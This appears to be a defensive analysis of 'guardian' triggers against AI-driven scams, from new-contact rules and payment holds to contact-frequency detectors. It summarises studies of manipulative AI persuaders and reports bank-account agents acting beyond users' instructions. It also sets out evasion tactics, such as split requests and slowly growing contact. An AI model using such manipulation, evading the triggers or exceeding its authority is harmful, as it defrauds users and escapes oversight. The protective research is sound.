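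Scammers can also use group chats to get introduced to people, without stealing an account. The Singapore police describe investment scams that begin with an advertisement for free tips. People who respond are invited to a WhatsApp group that calls itself a learning community, where a "mentor" recommends stocks and other scammers, posing as members, praise the advice. The consent rule would not stop someone who wants to join. WhatsApp's warning may even make matters worse, because it lists the groups that the user shares with the stranger, and a shared group could look like a reason to trust the mentor. A single AI persuader could play the mentor and all the fake members.

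Address-book rules also don't trigger when the persuader is an AI assistant or companion that the user chose to open. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, for example, the persuader was the shop's own chatbot. A guardian could treat the first use of an app as a new contact, but the user would then get only one warning, on the day they are most likely to expect it. A year later, the company could give the chatbot a new model or sales target, and the user would still see the same name and icon. For these apps, a change of model or operator might be a better trigger than the first conversation, but the guardian could detect it only if the company disclosed it.

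### How long a contact stays new

Any protection that applies only to new contacts eventually ends. If it covers numbers missing from the user's address book, it ends when the user saves the number, which a persuader can ask them to do on the first day. A time-based rule lasts longer. Lobste.rs, for example, restricts new accounts for 70 days, but a patient persuader can wait that long.

How much this wait hinders persuaders depends on whom they are after. Suppose a guardian treats every contact as new for 90 days, and each month a fifth of a persuader's remaining targets lose interest or talk to a friend who warns them. About 51% would remain after three months. A fraud gang would have lost about half its targets and paid its staff for those three months before receiving anything. An AI persuader might keep thousands of conversations going cheaply and could make up the loss by approaching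 twice as many people. If it wants one particular person's 100,000, the rule only delays it. It can also use the delay to gain that person's trust, so it might ask for more than it could have in the first week.

A guardian can make it harder for a contact to lose its "new" status by keeping its own record of the date of first contact and ignoring whether the user has saved the number. It can also treat a contact as new again when their encryption keys change or their account moves to another device. This would catch some hijacked accounts, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a friend buys a new phone.

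Even with these improvements, a persuader can avoid appearing new by waiting or borrowing an identity, and still reach its goal. Newness is most useful as a signal for measures minor enough to apply to every stranger, such as muting a group, showing the country of registration or blocking risky settings during a call. It would be a poor test for when to hold a payment. If the bank checked only payments prompted by new contacts, a persuader that had written to the saver every day since spring could collect the 100,000 without delay.

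## Requests for money, credentials or access

A trigger on requests works no matter how long the user has known the persuader. If a friend of eight months asks the saver for a password, the guardian reacts as it would to a stranger asking on the first day. The trigger can therefore cover the long, trusting conversations that newness rules miss. Its weakness is that a persuader can often get what it wants without asking for it.

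### Where a guardian can catch a request

A guardian on the saver's phone can act as soon as a message such as "could you lend me 2,000 until Friday?" arrives, before the saver replies. That may be days before a payment or only minutes. PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims made or authorised a payment within an hour of first contact. But the persuader may instead ask in a phone call or in an app that the guardian can't read.

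The guardian can instead wait until the user is about to hand something over. People usually type passwords and one-time codes into a form field, and software on the device can check which site the form belongs to. Password managers already offer a saved password only on the site where the user saved it, so they won't fill it in on a convincing copy of a bank's login page.

A guardian could treat one-time codes similarly. In the WhatsApp voting scam, for example, a rule could stop the victim from typing WhatsApp's code into an unrelated website, but it would not protect a victim who reads the code aloud over the phone.

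Businesses can also check their record of how to pay each supplier. If an email asks a company to pay a supplier into a different account, the company can compare the new account number with the one on file, whatever reason the sender gives.

### Recognising a request and judging it

Recognising a request is easier than judging whether it is justified, because the guardian only has to work out what the persuader wants the user to do. The persuader can't obscure this much, since the user has to understand it too. Judging the request takes outside facts that the guardian often lacks, such as whether a friend is really in hospital. Recognition becomes harder when the persuader and the user share context that the guardian lacks. For example, the user may understand "Let's do what we discussed" because of a phone call that the guardian had no access to.

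A few requests are never honest, so recognising them is enough to trigger protection. In July 2026, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported a warning from the US Federal Communications Commission that banks never call or text customers to ask them to move money to protect it. A guardian that fires on this request should raise few false alarms. Recognising a request for money is usually not enough, because landlords, schools and friends make honest ones all the time.

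The FCC's rule includes the caller's reason, which can blur the line between recognising and judging. A guardian can note that a caller said the money is in danger without deciding whether it is, so the trigger is still content-independent. But a caller who knows the rule could give a different reason, such as that the bank is moving customers to a better type of account. Any condition that spares honest callers also gives the persuader something to alter, so a broader rule covering anyone who claims to be the bank and asks for a transfer would be harder to avoid.

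It can also be unclear whether a message contains a request. Suppose the persuader writes, "I put 5,000 into this fund in March and took out 6,500 in June." The persuader hasn't requested anything, but the saver may well reply by asking how to join. An honest friend with a good fund could write the same sentence. To treat it as a request, the guardian would have to infer what the persuader hopes will happen, which is close to judging intent.

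### Changed supplier bank details

Criminals can divert a company's payments by posing as a supplier that has changed banks. Washington Trust Bank tells customers that this often starts with a hacked email account at either the supplier or the company. The criminals read the emails, learn when payments are due and time their request to match. With AI, they can copy the supplier's writing style, generate realistic invoices and fake a phone call confirming the change.

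An employee may find no signs of deception in a fraudulent email, because it can come from the right address at the right time. ICBA's *OCCIP issues alert on business email scams* (2026) summarises a US Treasury warning that a payment instruction can be technically legitimate and still fraudulent if someone has compromised the supplier's identity or the approval process behind it.

Such attacks are common. U.S. Bank's *Fight the battle against payments fraud* cites a 2026 survey in which nearly three quarters of businesses had faced business email compromise, the wider category of fraud through hacked or imitated email accounts. The Federal Reserve's *From Insight to Action* (2025) cites figures in which 60% of respondents named impersonation of a supplier as a leading tactic.

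The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, warned in its half-yearly risk report of November 12, 2026 that criminals' use of advanced AI amplifies fraud and cybersecurity concerns, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026). PYMNTS adds that the OCC sees AI enabling criminals to carry out impersonation and account takeover quickly and at scale.

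PYMNTS explains that before a bank releases a payment to a supplier's new account, it has to verify that the name on the account matches the intended payee and that the supplier requested the change. Neither check involves judging the email that asks for the change. Software can compare the names, although a criminal might pass the name check by opening an account under a very similar company name.

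Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* advises companies to check whether the supplier requested the change by using a different method of communication and the contact details on file, rather than replying to the email. An employee who calls the number on file should reach the real supplier, however well the criminal can imitate the supplier's voice. Employees should not treat an incoming call as confirmation of the change.

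A criminal who knows this rule could first ask the company to update the supplier's phone number, then wait a few weeks before asking it to change the bank account. The company therefore needs the same check for new contact details. It should also check bank account changes that arrive with small invoices. PYMNTS reports that 61% of surveyed firms reserve real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. If a company limited its call-backs in the same way, a criminal could get a new account accepted with a small invoice and collect the large payments later.

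False alarms from this trigger take little work to resolve. If a company has 400 suppliers and one in 20 changes banks each year, its staff make 20 extra phone calls a year. The advice predates the newest AI systems. In July 2024, Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, listed confirmation of wiring instructions among the controls that can stop impostors, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Head*. It is still good advice because it doesn't depend on how well the impostor writes. It is harder to say how much money call-backs save, since the surveys count attacks rather than payments that call-backs stopped.

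A call-back can't protect the saver from the persuader. It works for a company because the company knew its supplier before the criminal appeared. The saver's only contact details for the persuader came from the persuader, so calling would only confirm that the request came from the person the saver has been talking to. Someone else, such as a relative, needs to check the request.

### An AI that asks after a week of friendship

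*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI can build trust and then use it to get a request granted. The researchers studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend someone online for weeks or months before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on making contact and building trust. Senior staff took over to extract money, so most of the conversation took place before anyone mentioned a payment.

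The researchers recruited 36 people for the experiment. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were human. One partner was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added typing delays and small typos to its messages. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scam playbooks.

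On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

With 22 participants, the difference in compliance is about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, under different pretexts, so some of the difference may come from the apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, and real scammers would probably do better. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The experiment is better evidence that a current AI can get people to agree to a request after a week than that it outperforms professional criminals.

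Each time the AI succeeded, the participant installed an app, and a phone can detect an installation without access to the chat. A guardian could have started a protective measure each time, however much the participant liked the AI. The experiment included no such measure, so it doesn't show how many participants would have changed their minds.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether content filters can detect romance-baiting. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations, each covering seven days, and ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. None correctly detected any of the conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classified a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

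This result is weak evidence of how hard requests are to detect, because the conversations covered only first contact and trust-building, not the financial stage. The researchers also tested other scams, in which the threat or demand is in the text. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of conversations in which someone posed as a tax official and 75.6% of those in which a buyer pretended to have overpaid and asked for the difference back. The OpenAI and Google filters, which mainly detect abusive language, flagged none of these conversations.

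The researchers recommend detectors that follow a whole conversation and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of finance. These might act earlier than a trigger based on requests, but they would have to distinguish manipulation from honest friendship, since honest friends also talk about money.

### Chatbots that ask for personal details

A persuader may want information rather than money, for its own sake or to use in a later fraud. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each pairing of four strategies with three language models. The "benign" chatbot had ordinary instructions. The "direct" one asked for personal information at every turn. The "user-benefit" one was supposed to answer the person's question before asking for anything.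 The "reciprocal" one also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

More than 90% of the people who talked to the malicious chatbots disclosed personal data. Only 24% of people disclosed any on the researchers' comparison form, which offered a more personalised chat in return. More than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every individual request, compared with 6% for the form. A guardian that monitors only form fields would therefore miss chats, where people seem to reveal the most.

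The best strategy depends on what the persuader needs. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less than either, but far more than the benign one. Zhan and colleagues still call reciprocity the clear winner, because people found that chatbot less risky than the other malicious ones and were no more likely to report giving false information to it than to the benign one.

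The researchers could check some of these reports against participants' records on the recruitment site. Of the 40 people shown to have given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. A persuader that wants as much data as possible should ask for it directly, but one that needs a real name and address may well find a smaller amount of accurate data more useful.

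The three malicious chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they asked for personal data. People were much less suspicious when the requests came with sympathy, but a trigger that counts requests would have fired about as often on the sympathetic chatbot as on the blunt one. This makes a request trigger useful against a charming persuader.

A trigger based on frequent requests for personal data would be easier to run on chatbots than on people. In 85% of their conversations, the benign chatbots rarely asked for such data, so frequent requests would stand out. They would not stand out between people, because the details that participants disclosed most often were their age, hobbies and country, which any new friend might ask about.

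Llama 3 70B, the largest of the three models, collected more data than the other two, but people didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. They did feel it asked for too much, perhaps because it often put several questions in one message. A better-designed persuader could spread its questions over more messages.

### Getting the result without asking

A persuader that knows about the trigger can try to get the user to raise the subject first. Gressel and colleagues describe how scammers pose as wealthy and self-made, then gradually introduce their financial expertise as mentorship. One trafficking survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, partly so that targets would not think she was after their money. If the user eventually asks such a person how to invest, the persuader can answer without having raised the subject.

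A guardian can also monitor what the user sends, as well as what the persuader asks for. It could trigger when the saver is about to send a password or a passport scan, no matter who brought it up. This covers credentials and documents, but not money, which the saver sends through the bank rather than the chat.

Splitting a request into small parts can also get around the trigger. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, one of the direct chatbots asked where a participant lived, then asked for the specific city or area. Another chatbot suddenly asked for contact information after a participant had shared siblings' names, addresses and occupations, along with childhood memories. This was the question the participant found odd, although the earlier answers might have been more useful to someone planning to impersonate a relative.

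If a persuader collects personal information a piece at a time, a guardian can keep a list of what each contact has learned and trigger when the list becomes long or contains a risky combination. Language models can already find such information. Zhan and colleagues used one to search the conversations in their study for 103 categories of personal information, and it agreed closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.82). But an old friend would have the longest list, so the guardian would need to count only what a contact had learned recently. A patient persuader could then avoid triggering it by going more slowly. Splitting a request works less well for one-time codes, which are useful only when complete and usually expire within minutes.

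The most serious gap in the saver's protection is a payment that looks like their own investment. In romance-baiting, the victim opens an account on a fake trading platform. A copy of such a platform costs scammers little more than $200, according to one trafficking survivor. The platform shows impressive gains and often lets the victim withdraw some money early on. The persuader never has to ask for a loan or a gift, because the victim believes the money is still theirs. If the bank asks about the payment, the victim can honestly call it an investment, even without coaching.

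An explicit demand often comes only at the end. When victims try to withdraw their money, the platform's operators invent a fee or an account freeze to extract more. A trigger that fires whenever people are asked to pay before they can receive their own money would catch this and might prevent the final loss, but most of the saver's 100,000 could be gone by then.

### Which requests remain unavoidable

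A criminal who wants to divert a supplier's payments has to get the account number changed, unless they already control the supplier's account. A changed account number is the strongest request trigger because the company can see the change in its own records and check it with someone it already trusts.

A persuader can get a password or one-time code without asking for it in words, for example through a fake login page, but the user still has to disclose it. To take control of the user's phone, the persuader needs someone to install software or grant a permission. The guardian can detect these events, but only on the device it protects.

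A persuader can get a saver's money without ever asking for it. It can talk about its own success, wait for the saver's questions and let the trading platform give the payment instructions. Only the payment has to happen, and a hold can be placed on it even if nobody requested it.

A request trigger could still protect the saver if persuaders do much worse when they can't ask. Neither experiment measured this. Researchers could repeat the seven-day study with an AI that is allowed to praise the app but not to suggest installing it. If compliance fell from 46% to, say, 10%, the trigger would be useful even though persuaders can avoid it. If compliance stayed near 46%, the guardian would have to rely on detecting the payment.

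## Large and irreversible actions

A persuader can get the saver's money without ever asking for it, but the bank must eventually receive a payment instruction. That instruction includes an amount, a payee and a time, and a rule can use these facts alone. The strongest place for a trigger is therefore the point of execution, when an institution is about to carry out the user's decision.

A trigger at this point also means the bank doesn't have to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones, which it does badly. Gan (2026), who chairs Singapore's central bank, reports in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that victims made or authorised the transfers themselves in 79% of the country's scam cases in the first half of 2025. Even sophisticated systems struggle to identify these payments, he adds, and many of the payments they flag are legitimate.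 Chris Banks (2026), in *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*, puts the share of self-effected transfers at more than 80% for the first half of 2026 and argues that banks need connected information to recognise the fraudulent ones. Better information might reduce false alarms, but a bank can hold every unusually large payment without it.

The disadvantage is that the hold applies at execution, which is the last step. By then the saver may trust the persuader more than the bank, and the hold has to work against a decision the saver has already made.

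### Degrees of irreversibility

A hold is more useful when the action is harder to undo. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but only for a short period. Gan says that Singapore's banks try to recall the money once a customer reports a fraud, but that this can fail because scammers quickly move it through many accounts. Delaying withdrawals from the receiving account can lengthen that period. South Korean banks do this for accounts that have just received a large transfer.

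Cryptocurrency is harder to recover, because no bank can recall it once the owner has sent it to someone else's wallet. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2025 on Working Together to Fight Scams* (2025) reports that scammers in Singapore have started asking victims to convert their money to cryptocurrency before transferring it, which evades the banks' safeguards. The share of scam losses involving cryptocurrency rose from less than 10% in 2023 to almost 25% in 2024.

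Conversion also hides the irreversible step from the bank. When the saver buys cryptocurrency on an exchange, the bank sees a payment to a company, and the saver could still sell the coins and get most of the money back. The irreversible step comes later, when the saver sends the coins to the persuader. Either the exchange needs its own hold, or the bank has to treat the payment to the exchange as irreversible.

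Cash is at least as bad, because there may be no record of who received it once the saver has handed it to a courier. The withdrawal is therefore the bank's last chance to intervene.

A court can cancel a signed contract years later, but at great cost. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a woman whose partner had used improper influence to get her to take out a £384,000 mortgage with him in October 2013. The couple separated and fell behind on the payments, and in 2021 the bank went to court to take the house. She won in June 2025, almost 12 years after the mortgage began. The case did not restore the debt-free home and savings she had earlier exchanged for her partner's property.

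### Singapore's rule on emptied accounts

Since October 15, 2025, seven large retail banks in Singapore have used a trigger based almost entirely on arithmetic. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) explains that it covers current and savings accounts, including joint ones, with balances of at least S$50,000. The trigger fires when a transfer, together with withdrawals over the past 24 hours, would remove more than half of the balance. The bank then either holds that transfer for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with all later transfers out of the account.

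Suppose an account contains S$80,000. In the morning its owner sends S$30,000, which is 37.5% of the balance, and the money leaves immediately. In the afternoon the owner tries to send another S$15,000. That is less than a fifth of the original balance, but the two transfers add up to S$45,000, or about 56%, so the bank stops the second one. If the owner had sent the smaller amount first, the S$15,000 would have gone through and the bank would have stopped the S$30,000.

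The bank adds up a day's transfers, so a persuader gains nothing by splitting a large payment into small ones on the same afternoon, although it could still spread them over many days. If the saver's 100,000 were in Singapore dollars in one of these accounts, at most S$50,000 could leave in the first 24 hours without a hold. A percentage threshold exposes richer people to larger losses, since S$500,000 could leave an account with S$1 million in a day without a hold.

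Singapore first used this test against phishing scams in which thieves drained accounts without the owners' knowledge. *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*, published by Singapore Law Watch, describes the framework that the central bank finalised for these scams in October 2024. A hold on a phishing payment gives the owner time to notice it. When a scammer persuades the owner to make the transfer, the owner already knows about it and wants it to go through, so the hold has to give them time to reconsider, which the Association of Banks calls a "cognitive break".

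The bank notifies the customer immediately and explains how to cancel. If the customer does nothing, the bank automatically releases the payment after 24 hours, so the hold saves the money only if the customer changes their mind before then. A customer who needs the payment to go through sooner can verify it at a branch, at an ATM or by phone, depending on the bank.

The rule exempts recurring standing instructions, recurring direct debits and bill payments to organisations the bank has classified as billers. Customers cannot opt out by approving a transfer or recipient in advance. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) says this is for their safety. The reasoning is sound, because a persuader could ask the customer to grant any exemption that was available.

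Some customers objected, and one wrote to the *Straits Times* to ask banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts elsewhere. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that banks can't check who owns an account at another institution and have seen scams in which money moves between the victim's own accounts before it disappears. With that exemption, a persuader could have the saver move everything to a bank outside the scheme and send it on from there. A member of parliament raised the same question, and according to Fintech News Singapore, Gan answered that some inconvenience is necessary and advised customers to plan large transfers ahead.

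The banks say they haven't set the S$50,000 minimum lower because that could produce too many false alarms and inconvenience most customers. Many honest payments exceed half of a balance, such as a deposit on a flat or a move to an account with better interest. But the number of alerts doesn't reflect how much each loss hurts. Someone whose life savings are S$20,000 could lose all of it without triggering this rule, while someone with S$100,000 would have payments held once they exceeded half the balance. The banks' other fraud checks still cover smaller accounts, but they involve more judgment because they consider the customer's profile and spending patterns.

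The rule also has gaps that a persuader could learn from the banks' explanations. It covers only transfers through banking apps and websites, so the saver could withdraw the whole sum in cash at a branch. Banks apply the 50% test to each account separately, and three accounts with S$40,000 each would all fall below the minimum.

It is unclear how much money the rule saves. According to the announcement, the major banks' security measures averted S$78 million in losses, but that figure covers the first seven months of 2025, before the rule began. Useful evidence would include the share of held transfers that customers cancelled and how many of those were scams.

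### The British power to delay payments

British banks can delay a payment for longer than Singapore's, but only if they suspect fraud. Since October 30, 2024, regulations have allowed a bank to wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives a payment order, up to 72 hours longer than before. If the saver orders a payment on a Friday, the bank can delay it until the end of the following Thursday.

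The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. The bank must have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. The grounds must have an objective factual basis, not just speculation. According to the guidance, an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and by itself only gives the bank a reason to look further.

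This difference could decide whether the saver's payment is held at all. A payment of 100,000 to a new payee is unusual, and in Singapore its size would be enough to justify a hold. A British bank that wanted the extra days would need other evidence by the end of the next business day. It would probably start by asking the saver, who would sincerely call the payment an investment. The persuader would thus have influenced the evidence on which the trigger depends without ever speaking to the bank.

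The regulator's draft guidance included a more mechanical approach, a list of risk factors. Most of the respondents who commented on the list wanted to change or remove it. Some feared it would encourage firms to delay any payment that matched an item, while others supported it because they thought it would protect legitimate payments from delay. The regulator removed the list and left firms to judge each payment by its circumstances.

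A trigger that depends on judgment has some advantages over Singapore's. It should interrupt fewer honest payments, and it leads to an inquiry as well as a wait. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the payee's bank, to find out whether it should make the payment. It must tell the payer why it is suspicious, unless the law forbids that, and it may try to dissuade them from sending the money another way. If it finds that the payment should go ahead, it must release the money at once rather than wait for the fourth day. It must also cover interest and charges that the delay causes directly, but not a missed investment opportunity. The power to delay applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom, so it would not help if the persuader's account were abroad.

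No public figures show how well the power works. In June 2026, the Treasury was asked in a parliamentary question how often firms had used the power in 2025, and the number and value of the frauds it had interrupted. *Payments* (Blake, 2026), the Treasury minister's answer, gives no numbers. Blake says that firms decide case by case whether to use the power, that the Financial Conduct Authority is the responsible regulator, and that the Treasury does not collect data on it. The data may well exist, because the 2024 guidance tells firms to record their grounds for suspicion, the length of each delay and whether the payment finally went through. If the regulator published those records, researchers could at least see how often a delay ended in a refusal.

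### Guarantees in English law

English judges had to design a similar trigger for cases where the persuader was the customer's husband and the bank could not hear what he said to her. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), usually known as *Etridge (No 2)*, the House of Lords dealt with eight appeals together. In each, a wife had used her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Each wife later said she had signed because of her husband's undue influence, the legal term for influence misused to obtain consent.

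Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, held that a bank is "on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The same applies when the guarantor is a husband, an unmarried partner or anyone else whose relationship with the borrower is not commercial, such as a daughter or a junior employee. The trigger therefore depends only on the relationship and the type of transaction, not on what the borrower said or whether he said anything improper.

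The Court of Appeal had wanted a narrower test, under which the bank would also have to know that the couple lived together or that the wife placed implicit trust in her husband's handling of money. Lord Nicholls rejected this because banks need a test that is simple, clear and easy to apply. He also set the threshold far below what a court would need to infer undue influence, since the bank only has to decide whether to take a precaution, not whether someone did wrong.

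Despite the phrase "on inquiry", the bank doesn't have to investigate. Lord Nicholls thought it neither desirable nor practicable for a bank to find out whether a husband had pressured his wife, because nobody can regulate or investigate what the two say to each other at home, and most wives would resent the questions. The steps he required instead aim to reduce the risk of a wrong.

A bank that doesn't explain the risks itself can rely on a solicitor to do it. The bank must write to the wife directly, tell her why it wants a solicitor's confirmation, and ask her to choose the solicitor. It then sends the solicitor the financial facts, including how much the husband already owes and what the new loan is for. The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband, and explains in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and that the decision is hers alone. The bank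 must not proceed until she has replied, and it needs the solicitor's written confirmation. If it skips these steps and she later proves undue influence, she can have the guarantee set aside. This gives lenders a strong reason to comply, whereas British banks can choose not to use their power to delay payments.

The solicitor cannot normally veto the transaction, because a wife is free to make an unwise decision for her own reasons. The solicitor should refuse to continue only when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. The procedure therefore offers limited protection against a skilled persuader. Lord Bingham expected it to remove almost all the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had overborne or coerced her. As Lord Nicholls observed, a person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's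 influence, so the saver might accept a careful explanation of how they could lose the 100,000 and still pay.

The check can also become a formality. Counsel for the wives argued that solicitors' advice was often perfunctory and that the whole system was "a charade". Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. In response, he specified what the solicitor must cover, but he still allowed the husband's own solicitor to advise the wife, mainly to save money. The same trade-off between independence and cost arises when a guardian calls in a second person.

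The 2025 mortgage case was about how mechanical the trigger should be. Joint loans do not normally put the bank on inquiry, because both borrowers appear to benefit. The bank understood that most of this loan would repay an existing mortgage and buy a property for the couple to let, but that £39,500, about a tenth, would clear the man's car loan and credit card. The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole, asked as a matter of "fact and degree" whose purposes it served, and found that the bank had not been put on inquiry. The UK Supreme Court unanimously replaced this test with a bright-line rule that the bank must take the *Etridge* steps if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays off one borrower's debts. The court reasoned that the level of risk varies infinitely and is not for the lender to judge.

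The facts also show how a persuader could avoid even this clear rule. The man used money from the loan to pay his former wife in a divorce settlement, not to buy a property to let, and the bank did not know. The bank could see the part of the loan that triggered the rule only because it had insisted that he clear his other debts. If he had described the entire loan as joint spending and the bank had asked for nothing more, the rule would not have been triggered. A persuader can avoid a trigger that depends on a loan's stated purpose, but not one that depends on a wife's signature on a guarantee for her husband's debts, if the lender wants that guarantee.

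A bank could not copy the rule directly to protect the saver, because it has no record of the saver's relationship with the persuader. It could still use the same method of choosing types of transaction in which abuse is more likely and requiring an easy precaution every time. Giving someone else authority over an account would be one candidate.

### When the user's own agent can pay

So far the saver has had to give the payment instruction, but an AI agent with access to the account can give it instead. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted AI agents were accessing accounts at American banks, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those trying to contain the risks. Customers had generally supplied the login details themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions*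 (2026). Some agents attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions, according to the original report, quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) says banks were detecting and removing such agents.

An agent like this gives the persuader a second target, which can be manipulated while the saver is asleep. Persuasive text can make a language model abandon a correct answer, so the trigger can't be part of the agent. If the agent is instructed to ask before paying more than 1,000, a persuader who convinces it that a payment is urgent may also convince it that the instruction doesn't apply. A guardian on the saver's phone is little better if the agent controls the phone and can dismiss the guardian's warnings. The trigger has to be at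 the bank or in the payment system, where neither the agent nor anyone using its login can change the rule.

The bank should also apply the rule no matter who started the payment. An agent that uses the saver's password may look exactly like the saver, so a rule only for agents would often miss them. In its guidance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already expects banks to treat payments that companies start from a customer's account, with the customer's permission, like the customer's own unless the banks have objective, documented reasons not to. A running total, like Singapore's, also works when an agent makes payments quickly, because a hundred payments in a minute count towards the same limit as one large payment.

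A correctly placed trigger is still useless if the saver never hears about the hold. Singapore's banks notify customers on the same channel they used to make the transfer, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore. That works for a person, but if an agent made the transfer through the bank's website, the notice could appear in the session the agent controls, and the bank would release the money 24 hours later without the saver knowing. The notice needs to go to a device or address that the agent can't reach. For payments that an agent may have started, the bank should also reverse the default and cancel the payment unless the saver confirms it. A visit to a branch would be much stronger confirmation than a phone call, since software can now hold a conversation.

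The agent can safely keep the power to request holds and, usually, to cancel payments, because a mistake would do little more than cause a delay. The saver should decide whether to release a held payment or raise a limit. Singapore's banks also offer MoneyLock, which sets aside funds that nobody can access digitally. If the saver locked 90,000 of the 100,000, a persuader who had completely convinced the agent could take at most 10,000 without the saver's help.

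## Rising contact frequency and long sessions

A hold on a payment comes late, when the persuader may already have won the saver's trust. The persuader needs contact with the saver to win that trust, and a guardian can count how often they are in contact without reading the messages. If someone who wrote to the saver three times a day in March writes thirty times a day in May, the guardian can react weeks before anyone mentions money.

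### What a guardian can count

The simplest measure is the number of messages a day between the user and each contact. The messages a user sends are probably a better sign of engagement than the ones they receive, because anyone can flood a stranger with texts without getting a reply.

For calls and chatbots, time is a better measure. The guardian can record how long each session lasts, but it needs a rule for when a session ends. If a ten-minute gap ends a session, the saver could talk to the persuader for most of the day, take a ten-minute break every 50 minutes, and never have a session longer than an hour. Recording the total time per day avoids this problem.

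The guardian can also count contact at night, for example between midnight and 5 a.m. A sudden increase may mean the saver is losing sleep over the conversation, and few other people are available at that hour to give a second opinion.

Another measure is the share of the user's contact that goes to one party. Suppose the saver exchanges 50 messages a day, 20 of them with the persuader, which is 40%. If the saver then writes less to friends and the total drops to 25, the persuader's share doubles to 80%, although the persuader hasn't sent any more messages. The share can therefore reveal growing isolation that the other counts miss. It is also the hardest to measure, because the guardian needs access to every app the saver uses and still can't count in-person conversations.

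### Detecting a change from the baseline

A fixed limit doesn't account for how much people differ. A limit of 30 messages a day would trigger constantly for someone who chats with their sister all day, but it would miss the saver's new contact who goes from three messages a day to 25. A guardian that compares each contact with the user's usual level for that contact would trigger for the new contact but not for the sister.

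It shouldn't react to single days, since a birthday or a cancelled train can triple the number of messages. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, instead adds up the excess over many days:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the number of messages on day t, m is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total S starts at zero and can't fall below it. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h.

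Suppose m is 3 messages a day, k is 2 and h is 15. If a contact starts sending ten messages a day, each day adds 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. The total reaches 15 on day 3 and 20 on day 4, when the alarm sounds. At five messages a day, each day adds nothing, so the alarm never sounds. At six a day, the total grows by one a day and exceeds 15 on day 16. A single day with 12 messages raises the total to 7, and four ordinary days bring it back to zero.

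The allowance k determines the smallest lasting increase the detector can catch, and h determines how much excess it tolerates before reacting. With these numbers, even a persuader who knows both settings can send at most 5n + 15 messages in n days without raising the alarm, or 165 in a 30-day month. The limit applies to each contact, so a persuader could exceed it by splitting its messages among several identities, unless the guardian also monitors the total. A persuader could also write longer messages, which is a reason to count words or minutes as well.

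### How slow growth shifts the baseline

If the guardian sets m to the average of the previous 30 days, so that it keeps up with changing habits, a patient persuader can avoid triggering protection by increasing contact slowly. Suppose the persuader starts at three messages a day and adds one more every eight days. The average rises too, staying about two messages a day below the current count, and the allowance k covers that gap. After a year the persuader is sending 48 messages a day, and S has never risen above 1.

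If the guardian had kept m at 3, the alarm would have sounded on day 36, when the persuader was sending seven messages a day. But a fixed baseline would eventually raise false alarms about every friendship that has grown closer. One compromise is to let m rise by at most one message a day each quarter unless the user confirms that a larger increase is welcome. A persuader could ask the saver to confirm the increase, but the saver would at least see how much the contact has grown.

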